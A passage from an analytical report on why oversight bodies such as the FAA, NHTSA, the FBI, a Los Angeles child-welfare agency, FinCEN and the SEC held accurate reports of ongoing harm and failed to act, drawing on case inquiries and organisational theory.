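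Controllers must report certain events, including some in which aircraft come too close together. Between March 2013 and March 2024 they filed 172,518 mandatory reports about the airport's airspace, including 90 about close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes. Pilots sent 85 relevant reports to a voluntary programme between 2020 and 2024. In another voluntary report, from April 2024, an airline pilot described passing about 300 feet above a helicopter without a warning from controllers, and suggested better separation. The Army's system contained no near-miss reports from the area, yet in a 13-month sample, about half the helicopter flights on the northern stretch of Route 4 exceeded the altitude limit at some point.

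Radar recorded many more close encounters than people reported. In just over three years, airliners and helicopters came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times near the airport. In 85 of those encounters, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The FAA held the data but did not routinely combine records of such encounters for analysis.

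Besides filing reports, controllers proposed changes to the helicopter route and its chart. After a near-collision between a military helicopter and a regional jet in 2013, a working group from the tower proposed moving Route 4 away from the runway 33 approach. One member recalled hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of security or continuity of government, but the NTSB could find no written request or reply. The group later suggested marking the point where the route crossed the approach as a collision "hotspot" on the helicopter chart. The FAA's charting office accepted other changes the group proposed but refused this one because the term referred to movements on the ground. FAA rules also required an annual review of the chart, but the agency could not produce evidence that anyone had done one.

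The danger therefore remained for about 12 years, from the 2013 near miss until the collision. The FAA restricted the airspace immediately afterwards and removed that stretch of Route 4 from its charts on 14 March 2025, 44 days after the accident. The NTSB's list of causes began with the FAA's placement of the route and its failure to review routes and data or act on recommendations. The list also included the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet and the controllers' workload.

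People who report a fault in a hospital or a car factory often don't know how to fix it. Here the reporters proposed a specific remedy, which the FAA later carried out within weeks. It is not obvious that better reports or greater legal powers would have made the difference in 2013.

### The door plug, grounded in a day

The FAA can also act quickly. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that covers an unused emergency exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The seats beside the hole were empty, and nobody died. American operators must notify the NTSB of accidents immediately, but the crew had already declared an emergency and returned to Portland. Alaska Airlines grounded its other 737-9s that night. The next day the FAA grounded 171 aircraft with the same panel until mechanics had inspected them. Airlines soon found loose bolts on other aircraft,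 and the NTSB later established that Boeing's workers had not refitted the four bolts that should have held the Alaska Airlines panel in place. The grounded aircraft began returning to service about three weeks after the FAA's order.

The FAA used an emergency airworthiness directive both times, so legal authority doesn't explain why it gave pilots new information in 2018 but grounded aircraft in 2024. The amount of harm doesn't explain the difference either, since the first 737 MAX crash, in 2018, had killed 189 people.

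Cost and certainty are more plausible explanations for why the FAA grounded aircraft in January 2024 but not in 2018. In 2024 it expected each inspection to take four to eight hours, and it knew what would allow the aircraft to fly again, although it later required a more thorough check. Grounding the 737 MAX in 2018 would have meant waiting for new software with no firm date, and when the FAA eventually grounded the type, the order lasted 20 months. Officials in 2018 also had an alternative that seemed adequate, because pilots could in principle counteract MCAS, whereas in 2024 instructions to pilots could not fix a missing bolt.

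The evidence was also easier to interpret in 2024. The panel had come off an American airline's aircraft over American territory, and every similar aircraft might have the same fault. In 2018, Indonesia led the investigation, and both Boeing and the FAA thought a well-prepared crew could have saved the aircraft, which let them treat the crash as partly a matter of pilot training. The 2013 near miss over the Potomac left even less evidence because the two aircraft passed close to each other and landed normally.

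The FAA's experience with the 737 MAX may have contributed as much to the quick grounding as any of these factors. By 2024 the agency had been through years of hearings about its failure to ground the MAX, and its officials knew how damaging a second failure with a Boeing 737 would be for them. We cannot tell from the four cases which explanation matters most, because the door-plug case differs from the others in all of these ways. The cases do suggest that the FAA moves fastest after a visible failure. It restricted the Potomac airspace immediately after the 2025 collision, having left the controllers' proposal without a recorded answer for more than a decade.

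The door-plug order is also weak evidence that incident reporting leads to intervention. Nobody had noticed or reported the missing bolts before the panel blew out of the new aircraft. The FAA was responding to a widely publicized accident, and it would almost certainly have acted without any reporting law.

### Why inquiries cannot supply a rate

Inquiries can't show how often agencies act on reports of ongoing harm, because an inquiry starts from a disaster and works backwards to the reports, while an estimate has to start from all the reports and follow each one forward. Suppose two agencies each receive 100 true warnings of ongoing harm, and one acts on 95 of them and the other on 5. Three of the first agency's 5 neglected warnings end in disaster, but the second agency is luckier, and only three of its 95 do. Each agency then faces three inquiries, and every inquiry finds a neglected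 warning. Someone who read only the inquiries could not tell which agency acted on 95% of its warnings and which acted on 5%.

Successful interventions rarely attract an inquiry. NHTSA told the auditors that it had conducted 1,060 defect investigations over ten years, which led to 1,889 recalls. If the FAA had moved Route 4 in 2013, the collision would not have happened, and no one could have named the people who were saved. Including one success, the door-plug grounding, alongside three failures does not correct this imbalance, because the ratio reflects only the choice of cases.

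Auditors can partly avoid this problem by looking beyond the case that prompted the audit. The Office of Inspector General examined all 56 proposals for investigating safety defects in light vehicles that NHTSA considered in 2013. NHTSA did not investigate 32 of them, and for 18 of those it had recorded no justification. Because the audit covered every proposal, these figures can be used to calculate a rate, but only for one step in the chain from report to intervention. They do not show how many of the 32 proposals concerned genuine defects.

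Hindsight bias is a separate problem, because people who know how events turned out tend to overestimate how predictable the outcome was. Ninety reports of close calls look damning when an investigator lists them together after a collision, but they had arrived at a rate of about eight a year, one for every 1,900 or so mandatory reports about the same airspace. The more than 15,000 radar encounters that ended without a collision are also hard to interpret, because the count includes cases in which pilots could see each other and were deliberately keeping clear.

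Other statistics made the airport look less dangerous. Collision-avoidance systems on aircraft instruct pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Near Washington National they did so 13.9 times per 10,000 flights, well below the national average of 21.7, and the airport ranked 114th out of 257. The figure was misleading because the systems suppress these instructions below 900 feet, and Route 4 crossed the approach below that height. People who looked at the available data before the accident missed the danger. The NTSB learned that a national data-sharing programme had detected some collision risk near two bridges, though not at the crossing itself. The controllers' union said that its joint reviews of voluntary reports had revealed no increased risk at the airport.

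The collision also depended on events that nobody could have predicted from incident reports. Homendy told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026) that someone in the helicopter had pressed a radio switch for 0.8 seconds, blocking part of the controller's instruction to pass behind the jet. One controller was handling both helicopters and airliners, although enough staff were present to divide the work. On another night, the same route would probably have led to one more close call, and the decision to leave the route unchanged would still have looked reasonable.

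NHTSA's staff faced a similar difficulty on a larger scale. Over ten years, 28 screeners, analysts and investigators received 1.6 million records, or about 5,800 per person per year. In 2014 a single employee did the initial screening of about 330 complaints a day, usually spending seconds on each, and set aside about 90% of them. Even the summary statistics on the Cobalt conflicted. In a 2011 comparison of 22 vehicles with possible air-bag problems, it ranked second for injuries and fourth for deaths, but fifteenth for consumer complaints. The injury and death rankings stand out to anyone who now knows about the switch, but NHTSA's investigator had relied on complaints.

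The best check on hindsight is whether anyone reached the right conclusion from the evidence available at the time. The Wisconsin trooper did in 2007, and so did the controllers who wanted to move Route 4 in 2013. Three months before the second 737 MAX crash, the FAA's own analysts had quantified the danger and given officials an explicit forecast of fatal crashes. Hindsight is the weakest excuse for the FAA, because its officials had that forecast and did not have to pick out a faint signal from thousands.

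An early warning that proved correct should be judged against all the similar warnings that were made. NHTSA's screeners proposed dozens of investigations a year, and controllers at other airports may have asked for route changes that turned out to be unnecessary. To judge how unreasonable it was to ignore the Washington controllers, one would need to know how many such requests the FAA had refused and how many of those refusals ended in an accident. Investigators looking into one collision have little reason to collect those figures.

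## Inquiries into abuse and financial crime

Nobody in the transport cases was deliberately hiding the danger, but an abuser or a fraudster has good reason to mislead investigators. An official who steps in too early may also ruin an innocent person. Officials have to weigh a report against a suspect's denial, often without physical evidence, so they can make mistakes in more ways.

### Larry Nassar and the FBI

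Larry Nassar was the team doctor of USA Gymnastics, the sport's national governing body, and sexually abused athletes while pretending to treat them. He also saw patients at Michigan State University, a high school and the gymnastics club Twistars. On 28 July 2015 Stephen Penny, the president of USA Gymnastics, reported him to the Indianapolis office of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). Penny described the accounts of three gymnasts, all minors at the time of the alleged assaults, and said they were all available for interview. He also passed on Nassar's defence that he had been performing a legitimate medical procedure.

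Federal law did not yet require sports bodies to report abuse, but FBI policy required every employee to report suspected child abuse immediately to the state, local or tribal authority that could investigate it or protect the child. The mandatory report in this case was therefore the FBI's responsibility, and its Indianapolis office never made it.

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Investigation and Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Handling of Allegations* (2021) gives a dated account of what the agents did instead. They waited five weeks, interviewed one gymnast by telephone on 2 September, and never spoke to the other two. That day a federal prosecutor advised them to transfer the case to the FBI's office in Lansing, Michigan, near the university. Two days later W. Jay Abbott, who ran the Indianapolis office, told Penny by email that the FBI in Michigan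 had the results of the interviews, but Lansing had received nothing. The supervisor who handled the matter said he had filled in an electronic transfer form, but no one could find it. His office had not opened a file, and its written record was eight pages of handwritten notes and some emails and text messages.

The FBI then did nothing for eight months. In May 2016 USA Gymnastics took the same allegations to the FBI's Los Angeles office, where agents opened an investigation and interviewed several of Nassar's alleged victims. But they did not alert the police in Michigan or Texas, where he had treated gymnasts, and he continued to see patients. On 20 August a former gymnast complained to the Michigan State University police. The university suspended Nassar from clinical work the next day, almost 13 months after Penny's meeting in Indianapolis. Dozens of other women and girls came forward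 after *The Indianapolis Star* published two gymnasts' accounts in September. Nassar later pleaded guilty in federal and state courts and will spend the rest of his life in prison.

Documents from civil lawsuits allege that Nassar abused about 70 or more young athletes between the report to the FBI's Indianapolis office and the late summer of 2016. For many of them the abuse had begun before July 2015, so prompt action could have spared them only the later assaults. The inspector general told the Senate that the abuse "very well could and should have been stopped sooner" (Horowitz 2021, *Statement of Michael E. Horowitz*). The university's quick reaction in 2016 supports his view. But it had cleared Nassar after a patient complained in 2014, and it might have believed him again in 2015.

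The agents gave several explanations. The Indianapolis supervisor thought that Nassar had probably not broken federal law, and that any crime had happened outside his district. He had not written up the July meeting because there was no file to put it in, and because all three FBI officials who attended were supervisors and he did not know whose job it was. He and a colleague said they had told Penny to go to the local police, but FBI policy required agents to make such reports themselves. In Los Angeles, an agent wanted to verify the allegations first in case he might "unnecessarily ruin somebody's career". The inspector general thought this a fair concern in general but not in Nassar's case. Several gymnasts had made allegations, and USA Gymnastics had already told its long-serving doctor to stay away from its events. Neither FBI office had an undercover operation to protect. Any doubt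 that the case was federal was a further reason to call the local police.

Abbott had also discussed a job at the US Olympic Committee with Penny while the FBI still had the case, and later lied to the inspector general's investigators about applying for it. The investigators found no evidence that anyone in Indianapolis had meant to interfere with the case. The FBI called the conduct "inexcusable and a discredit" to the agency (Balsamo and Tucker, 2021) and stressed that the Indianapolis supervisor had "violated multiple policies" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021). But the more diligent Los Angeles office also failed to warn local police, so that failure cannot have been one agent's fault.

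The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Handling of Tips* (2024) later confirmed that the problem was wider. Auditors reviewed 327 FBI records of alleged physical sexual offences against children, mostly from after the FBI had tightened its rules in response to the Nassar case. They found no evidence of the required report to local police in 47% of incidents. In 40% they found no evidence that the FBI had responded within 24 hours to an allegation of active or ongoing abuse. FBI offices now had to confirm by voice that they had received a transferred case, the step that had failed in 2015, but only one of the 26 transfers in the sample fully complied. In one case agents took no appropriate action against a registered sex offender for more than a year, during which he allegedly abused at least one more child.

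These percentages may overstate the failures, because an agent can phone the police and forget to record it. The auditors also found that FBI employees made substantially more mandatory reports after the new policy. But the auditors referred 42 of the 327 incidents to FBI headquarters as possibly needing immediate attention.

### Gabriel Fernandez and the county's social workers

Gabriel Fernandez was seven in October 2012, when he went to live with his mother and her boyfriend in Palmdale, in Los Angeles County. California law requires teachers to report suspected child abuse. On 30 October his teacher called the hotline of the county's Department of Children and Family Services. Gabriel had told her that his mother had hit him with a belt buckle and made him bleed, and the teacher could see bruises on his face and hand. The department had already received four referrals about the family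 and judged them all unfounded.

Unlike the FBI in Indianapolis, the department recorded the report and investigated it at once. The California Court of Appeal's opinion in *Bom v. Superior Court* (2020) describes the department's response. A social worker phoned the mother to arrange a visit, and on 1 November the mother admitted spanking Gabriel with a belt once. Gabriel said that what he had told his teacher was a joke. On 29 November the teacher reported that Gabriel had a cut lip and had told her his mother had punched him. At home that day, he told the social worker that he had bitten his lip. On 29 January the teacher reported bruises and swelling on his face. Gabriel had told her, once they were alone, that his mother had shot him with a BB gun. The social worker phoned the mother, who said he had fallen off a bunk bed, and that afternoon Gabriel and his siblings all said the same.

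The department decided that the evidence of physical abuse was inconclusive, although its scoring method put the family at "very high" risk. It moved the case to a unit that offers families voluntary counselling, rather than going to court. In February the counsellor told the department and the sheriff that Gabriel had written a suicide note. Deputies visited the home but arrested nobody. In March the mother refused further counselling, and the social worker then in charge recommended closing the case. The family was by then rated "high" risk, and the department's rules did not allow staff to close a case at that level unless a supervisor overrode the score. A supervisor lowered it to "moderate", on the grounds that the mother was providing a safe home, and approved the closure on 7 April.

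In early May the teacher left messages for the first social worker saying that Gabriel had returned to school with a red eye, peeling skin and marks on his neck, but the social worker did not reply. On 23 May his mother called an ambulance, and he died the next day, less than seven months after the teacher's first call. The coroner found ribs that had broken weeks earlier and BB pellets in his body.

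Gabriel repeatedly accused his mother at school but retracted the accusation at home, and the social worker failed to establish which version was true. A child who lives with an abuser has a motive to retract. Phoning the suspect before a visit also gives the family time to agree on a story, though nothing in the court's opinion proves that this happened here.

The teacher reported new injuries four times, but only her first report went through the hotline. The social worker then gave her a direct number, which she used for the other three. The social worker did not refer those injuries to the hotline either. A statistician working from hotline records would therefore see one report from the teacher, followed by an investigation, several home visits and counselling, even though nobody had intervened to protect Gabriel after any of her four reports.

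Los Angeles County set up its Blue Ribbon Commission on Child Protection a month after his death. The commission's final report, *The Road to Safety for Our Children* (2014), described caseloads far above recommended levels and a department that often sent its least experienced social workers to assess complicated emergencies. Police forces sometimes failed to share reports of abuse and were slow to retrieve those the department had sent. The social workers' union agreed about the caseloads in SEIU 721's *LA County Social Workers Respond to Blue Ribbon Report*. Dan Scott, a commissioner who had retired from the sheriff's department, said that law enforcement and the child-protection department had both failed, according to ABC7's *LA County child welfare system 'in crisis,' commission says* (2014).

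The commission also examined the files of 28 children who had died from abuse or neglect, and found that 22 of the families (79%) had earlier reports to the hotline. Among all referrals between 2008 and 2013, 59% concerned people with earlier referrals. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a family with many referrals counts once in the first and repeatedly in the second. Even so, they suggest that an earlier report alone is a poor way to find the children in most danger. The hotline received about 180,000 referrals in 2013, while caregivers killed 24 children in the county in 2011. Gabriel's social workers had much more evidence than an earlier report, including fresh injuries, his own statements and the department's risk score.

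A jury convicted Gabriel's mother's boyfriend of murder, and his mother pleaded guilty to it. Prosecutors also charged two social workers and two supervisors with felony child abuse and falsifying public records. In 2020 the California Court of Appeal held that there were no grounds to try them. It found that they had no legal duty to control Gabriel's abusers, that he had not been in their care or custody, and that they were not "officers" under the public-records law. The court later refused to reconsider, according to The Chronicle of Social Change's *Appeals Court Refuses to Reconsider Dismissed Charges Against Social Workers*. The court decided whether two criminal statutes applied, not whether the social workers had done their jobs well.

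Californian law draws a similar line in civil cases. In 2025 an appeal court held that a social worker's choice not to investigate a report of sexual abuse in foster care was discretionary and therefore immune from a lawsuit, according to the Daily Journal. In 2015 the California Supreme Court held that a sheriff's department had been obliged to pass an emergency call about a child to the welfare agency. The department had not done so, and about three weeks after the call the child suffered severe head injuries. The law can therefore compel an agency to forward a report, which takes no judgement, but gives it wide freedom in deciding how to respond.

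### The FinCEN Files

The American banks in Takáts's model of money laundering have to report suspicious transactions to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which makes the reports available to investigators. In September 2020 BuzzFeed News, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) and their partners published stories based on more than 2,100 leaked reports. These covered at least $2 trillion of transactions, according to Axios' *Leaked Treasury documents reveal how dirty money moves through global banking system* (2020). The banks had told the government of their suspicions but in many cases had kept moving the money.

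The reporting rules allowed this because filing a report did not oblige a bank to refuse the payment or close the account. The rules also did not require FinCEN to approve the payment, whereas some other countries suspend a transaction once a bank reports it. A bank that detected suspicious activity worth $5,000 or more generally had 30 days to file, or 60 if it could not identify a suspect. If the matter was urgent, it also had to telephone the authorities. The bank could not tell the customer about the report, and it was expected to file again every few months if the activity continued.

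Other laws limit the bank's choice. Sanctions rules require banks to block payments involving people and companies on government lists, and a bank that knowingly handles the proceeds of crime may be guilty of money laundering even if it has filed a report. But a bank that suspects a crime usually doesn't know that one has occurred. In those cases it could decide for itself whether to stop the transaction, and The Asian Banker explained that it could often just file a report instead.

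There are good reasons to leave the choice to banks. A sudden refusal can alert a criminal, and police sometimes ask a bank to keep an account open so they can trace the money. Many suspicions are also mistaken, and an innocent company whose payments stop may be unable to pay its staff. But the bank earns fees as long as the customer stays, while a report takes only some staff time. If the law punishes banks for not reporting but lets them decide whether to continue, a bank will often make the most money by filing a report and keeping the customer. Takáts's model does not cover this problem because the bank in it chooses only whether to monitor and report.

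The journalists found many signs that banks had done this. OCCRP's *Global Banks Defy U.S. Crackdowns By Serving Oligarchs, Criminals, and Terrorists* (2020) reported that JPMorgan, HSBC, Standard Chartered, Deutsche Bank and Bank of New York Mellon kept profiting from dangerous clients even after American authorities had fined them for earlier failures. ICIJ found that in half the leaked reports, the bank lacked information about at least one of the entities behind the transactions. In 160 reports, the bank had asked for more details about a company and received no reply.

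ICIJ's *FINCEN FILES* quotes JPMorgan's response that it had taken a "leadership role" in "proactive intelligence-led investigations". Before publication, FinCEN had warned that disclosing suspicious activity reports without authorisation was a crime and could compromise investigations. This secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge how the agency responds to any given report.

The leaked reports cover payments made between 1999 and 2017, and their subjects range from suspected fraudsters to oligarchs, so no single duration or ending applies to all of them. They are also weaker evidence of harm than the facts about Nassar or Gabriel's mother, because a suspicious activity report records a compliance officer's concern and is not proof of a crime, as Oštro, an ICIJ partner, noted. Deutsche Bank and JPMorgan account for about $1.8 trillion of the total, so the headline figure is weak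 evidence about other banks. The leaked reports were also a tiny and unrepresentative fraction of the millions that banks had filed. They do show that a bank could comply with its reporting duty and still supply the service that its own staff suspected a criminal was using.

### Bernard Madoff and the SEC

The people who warned the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about Bernard Madoff did so voluntarily, so the case cannot show how well mandatory reporting works. It is relevant because the SEC received a correct and detailed report, investigated, and still missed the fraud.

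Madoff told investors that he earned steady returns by buying shares and limiting losses with options, which are contracts to buy or sell at a fixed price. He was actually running a Ponzi scheme, paying existing investors with money from new ones. Harry Markopolos, a specialist in options, began warning the SEC in 2000 after trying to reproduce Madoff's results and concluding that nobody could. In 2005 he sent it a much longer analysis with about 30 warning signs. One was that Madoff's supposed strategy would have required more options than existed on the market, which a regulator could check without trusting either man.

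SEC staff examined or investigated Madoff's business several times, and sometimes caught him contradicting himself. But they never obtained the independent trading records that would have exposed the fraud. One team drafted a request for such data but did not send it because it thought the material would take too long to review. Staff discounted Markopolos partly because he was neither an employee of Madoff's firm nor one of its investors. They mostly looked for more familiar offences, such as trading ahead of customers' orders. The SEC opened an investigation after the 2005 analysis, which led Madoff to register as an investment adviser, but closed it without finding the fraud.

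The scheme lasted until December 2008, eight years after Markopolos's first warning. During the financial crisis, investors asked to withdraw more money than Madoff had, and he confessed to his sons, who turned him in.

In 2009, David Kotz, the SEC's inspector general, concluded that the agency had received "more than ample information" in detailed complaints to justify a thorough investigation, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Inspector General Report* (2009). His investigators found no evidence that the romance between an SEC official and Madoff's niece, or any financial or other improper connection with Madoff, had influenced the staff's work, according to the executive summary of the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme*. They attributed much of the failure to inexperienced staff who did not understand Madoff's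 claimed strategy well enough to test it. The SEC's new chair, Mary Schapiro, did not dispute the failure and said the agency was reforming how it handled tips and trained its examiners.

Lack of expertise was only part of the problem. An official who could not follow the argument about options could still have asked an outside institution whether the trades had taken place. But staff who understood the argument would have known how important the answer was, and would have been less likely to abandon a request for data because it was too much work.

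### How the failures differ

In each of these cases the harm continued even though someone had reported it, so a stricter duty to report would not in itself have stopped it. The FBI needed someone to make sure Penny's allegations reached an office that would act on them. Gabriel's social workers needed a better way to test his mother's explanations, and a supervisor less willing to override the risk score. The SEC had investigators on the case but needed people who could understand Markopolos's argument. The FinCEN Files are different because the system could work as designed while the suspicious payments continued.

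Wider legal powers would not have helped much in three of the cases, because the agencies could already have acted. The FBI could have called the Michigan police on the first day. The Los Angeles department could have asked a court to protect Gabriel, and the SEC could have asked one to freeze Madoff's assets once it had evidence of fraud. Only FinCEN lacked a general power to halt the reported activity, and even in that case the banks could have refused the payments.

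Ordinary statistics would not have shown any of the four cases as a failure. Penny's first report would be missing from any count based on FBI files, because the Indianapolis office never opened one. Gabriel's case would look like a referral that the department had investigated and resolved with counselling. A suspicious activity report counts as a success for the bank's compliance department, whether or not the payments stop. The SEC's investigation of Madoff would appear among cases closed without a finding of fraud.

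## Why institutions that hold reports do not act

The inquiries point to many institutional reasons why an oversight body can hold a true report and still let the harm continue. Most of the cases involved several at once, and fixing one often leaves the others in place.

### Missing powers, missing proof and scattered evidence

FinCEN had no general power to halt the payments that banks reported, and an agency that cannot halt an activity also has less reason to investigate it. The remedy is to give the agency that power, or to suspend the reported activity automatically until the agency clears it. But new powers do not help where the agency already has enough, as the FBI did in Larry Nassar's case.

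An agency with the power to act may still face a standard of proof that a single report cannot meet. Gabriel Fernandez's social workers judged the evidence of abuse inconclusive after he retracted at home what he had told his teacher. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a type of hospital infusion pump, which feeds drugs into a patient's vein, has a fault that causes overdoses. A hospital reports a suspicious overdose, and such a report is ten times as likely if the fault is real. The odds of a fault rise from 2:98 to 20:98, which is a probability of 17%. If the law lets the regulator withdraw the pumps only when a fault is more likely than not, the regulator must leave them in use. The remedy is to require less proof for a temporary order than for a permanent ban or a punishment.

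A second, independent report from another hospital would raise the odds to 200:98, or 67%, and satisfy the law. But this works only if somebody combines the two reports. If two officials read one report each, both will arrive at 17% and may close the file. Similarly, staff and manufacturer had filed descriptions of GM's ignition switch defect under several unrelated headings. Agencies can reduce this problem by making records searchable by product or person, and by requiring staff to check earlier reports before closing a new one. They also have to check whether the reports are independent. If ten nurses report the same rumour after reading about it in a newspaper, their reports contain little more information than one.

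### Too many reports, too few people who understand them

Some agencies, such as NHTSA, receive more reports than their staff can read properly. The political scientist Michael Lipsky studied how officials such as police officers, teachers and welfare workers cope with this kind of pressure. *Rationing Services* starts from his premise that demand for a free public service has no theoretical limit, so the people who provide it must ration it.

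Much of this rationing is informal. Lipsky describes housing inspectors in Boston who could drop a case after three failed attempts to reach the person who had complained. Some telephoned when that person was unlikely to be home. New York City tightened its welfare application process, partly by demanding more documents, and this cut the acceptance rate for new cases at seven centres by 17%. Managers usually prefer to serve more people less well, because they can count cases but can't easily measure the value of the service. A safety agency has the same difficulty, since it knows how many reports it closed but seldom how many injuries it prevented.

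Lipsky predicts that if demand rises and resources do not, officials will ration more severely somewhere else. His account therefore implies that if a law doubles the number of reports without adding staff, officials will read reports faster and close files on weaker grounds. An agency that received many more reports with the same staff and methods, and still investigated the same share as thoroughly, would be evidence against him. His account explains little about Nassar's case, in which three FBI supervisors heard the allegations in person and then failed to open a file.

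Lipsky allows for exceptions, such as new agencies, which often seek more clients to prove their worth, and police and medical emergency services, which deliberately look for the most urgent cases. A new reporting office may therefore welcome more reports than it can handle. Macrae's *The problem with incident reporting* describes a similar attitude among healthcare organisations, which celebrate rising numbers of reports, whereas airline investigators worry about having too many. Patient falls made up about a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents reported to the National Health Service's system, and Macrae suggests recording common falls by other means. The remedies for overload are to raise the reporting threshold for familiar events, hire more investigators and improve the screening.

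The SEC's examiners did not understand the options strategy that Bernard Madoff claimed to use, so more staff alone would not have been enough. People who cannot judge a technical argument tend to judge what they do understand, such as the credentials of the person making it. The SEC's staff discounted Harry Markopolos's reports about Madoff partly because he was an outsider. An agency with this problem needs its own specialists, or the money and authority to consult outside ones quickly.

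### Shared responsibility, dependence and completed forms

If several bodies know about a danger, each can assume that another is dealing with it. Two FBI offices and a sports federation knew of the allegations against Nassar, and for months nobody told the local police. Sending a report to more authorities can make this worse, because it gives each one a better excuse to wait. The remedy is to keep one named office responsible until another confirms that it has taken over. Someone also has to check that this happens, since FBI staff largely ignored a similar rule introduced later.

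Oversight bodies also depend on the organisations that report to them. They may lack any other source of information, as NHTSA did when it relied on manufacturers' honesty instead of inspecting their records. Or they may need an organisation's goodwill to keep receiving candid reports, and a harsh response could damage it. Giving inspectors direct access to the organisation's data makes them less dependent on its reports. To protect goodwill, a government can separate the people who collect confidential reports from those who issue orders, although someone must then pass on urgent warnings.

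Finally, both the sender and the recipient may treat their duty as complete once the report is filed. The banks in the FinCEN Files reported suspicious customers and kept serving them. Macrae finds a milder version in hospitals, where staff may come to treat reporting as a way to log a problem and wait for someone else to fix it. *Patient safety's missing link* (Hibbert, Healey and colleagues, 2016) likewise observes that healthcare has concentrated on reporting incidents rather than responding to them. A law can address both by requiring the organisation to contain the harm as well as report it, and requiring the agency to record a reasoned decision by a fixed date.

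### Why a warning can look ordinary

Officials who fail to recognise a danger will not act on it, even with better rules and more staff. Turner (1976), in *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, argued that disasters incubate while events that conflict with people's beliefs about what is safe accumulate unnoticed, until one more event sets off the disaster. According to *Barry Turner*, a review of his work, people overlook or misread these events because they hold rigid beliefs, concentrate on a "decoy" problem that hides a bigger one, or disregard complaints from outsiders. Tombs (1990) quotes Turner's view that the people able to act on the relevant information do not get it in time, or in a form they can use.

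Turner thought the final error mattered relatively little once enough had gone wrong beforehand. The collision over the Potomac fits this description, because a badly timed press of a radio switch was dangerous only on a route that already passed too close to landing aircraft. He also thought inquiries turned vague problems into well-defined ones. In 2007 NHTSA's staff knew of stalling engines and of air bags that failed to inflate but did not see them as one problem, whereas after 2014 anyone could explain GM's defect in a sentence.

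Inquiries seldom examine organisations that never had a disaster. If those organisations had accumulated just as many neglected warnings, Turner's idea of incubation would not explain why disasters happen. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) uses the 1988 fuselage failure of an Aloha Airlines aircraft to argue that some accidents are unavoidable, which would mean that better attention to warnings could not prevent them all. The 737 MAX also fits Turner's account poorly, because the FAA had a usable numerical forecast of further crashes in time to act on it and left the aircraft in service.

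The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how people with the relevant information can stop seeing it as alarming. Her main case is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986 because rubber-like seals called O-rings had failed. A presidential commission blamed NASA managers who, under pressure to stay on schedule, had broken rules and overruled worried engineers. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) explains that she started with the same view but abandoned it after working through NASA's archive of more than 122,000 pages.

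She found that many of the supposed violations complied with NASA's rules. At NASA, a "launch constraint" required an extra review, and a waiver was the signed record of an exception that engineers had analysed. In 1985, for example, managers placed a constraint on the shuttle's boosters and then waived it before every flight. The commission mistook this for ignoring an order not to fly.

Engineers came to accept O-ring damage through a similar routine. They found damage after a flight, treated it as a possible danger, analysed it and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. When the next flight succeeded, their decision seemed correct and became a precedent for accepting more damage. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. Each successful launch made the damage seem less dangerous, much as thousands of close encounters without a collision made the airspace near Washington's airport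 seem safe.

Other people at NASA did not correct the engineers because the organisation's structure hid how serious the problem was, even though everyone knew about the damage. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy. At the lowest level of review, engineers argued all day over thick packages of charts, but by the time the matter reached the top, it took up two pages and ten minutes. Outside safety regulators inspected infrequently and heard only about problems that NASA's engineers already considered serious. An engineer's 1985 warning of "catastrophe" did not help either, because NASA used that word as a formal category for more than 700 shuttle parts.

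Proof that the managers thought the launch unacceptably dangerous and went ahead anyway would count against Vaughan's account. Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who had objected most strongly to the launch, complained that her account made the participants "sound like puppets". His dissent shows that people inside an organisation can resist its habits. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan cites a review that found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies. But she also notes that Ford's executives had compared the cost of redesigning the Pinto with the value of the lives a redesign would save. Normalisation is not inevitable either, since Vaughan (2024) treats air traffic control as a "negative case" that mostly gets things right.

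If Vaughan is right, heavier penalties will do little, because people do not believe they are doing anything wrong. A better remedy would be to set a limit in advance, such as a maximum amount of damage, and have an outsider with access to the raw data decide whether to exceed it.

In *Early warnings, weak signals and learning from healthcare disasters*, Macrae argues that whether people miss or discount a weak warning depends on what they routinely notice and take for granted. Reports are usually brief and ambiguous, so he thinks they are mainly useful for prompting an inquiry. Counting them can mislead, because a decline may mean either that the hazard has gone or that people have grown used to it and stopped reporting. NHTSA's staff stopped pursuing the Cobalt in 2010 because of a lower complaint rate. Macrae advises regulators to look actively for what they do not understand, keep an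 updated list of the specific failures they fear, and publish what they learn about risks across the system.

His scepticism about large collections of reports would be mistaken if analysts regularly found dangers in them that investigations of individual cases had missed. *Opportunities for incident reporting*, a reply by researchers who had analysed more than 50,000 primary care reports from England and Wales, argues that such collections do contain useful lessons. The GM case partly supports both sides. The Wisconsin trooper identified the fault by investigating one crash closely, but also needed five similar complaints from NHTSA's database. Neither view explains the failure to protect Gabriel Fernandez, because his teacher's warnings were not weak.

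### The case for caution

Officials who recognise a danger may still hesitate to order a stop, because a mistaken one is costly and everyone knows who ordered it. If the FAA had grounded the 737 MAX in 2018, airlines and passengers would have felt the loss at once, but no one would have seen the benefit. Governments can make officials less reluctant by allowing smaller and shorter stops, protecting those who act reasonably on the evidence, and reviewing delays as critically as they review stops.

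Officials also have good reasons for caution that are unrelated to protecting themselves. Most reports do not justify a stop. Los Angeles County's child-abuse hotline received roughly 7,500 referrals in 2013 for every child killed by a caregiver in 2011. Many more children suffer serious abuse without dying, but removing every child named in a referral would still separate a huge number of families for no benefit.

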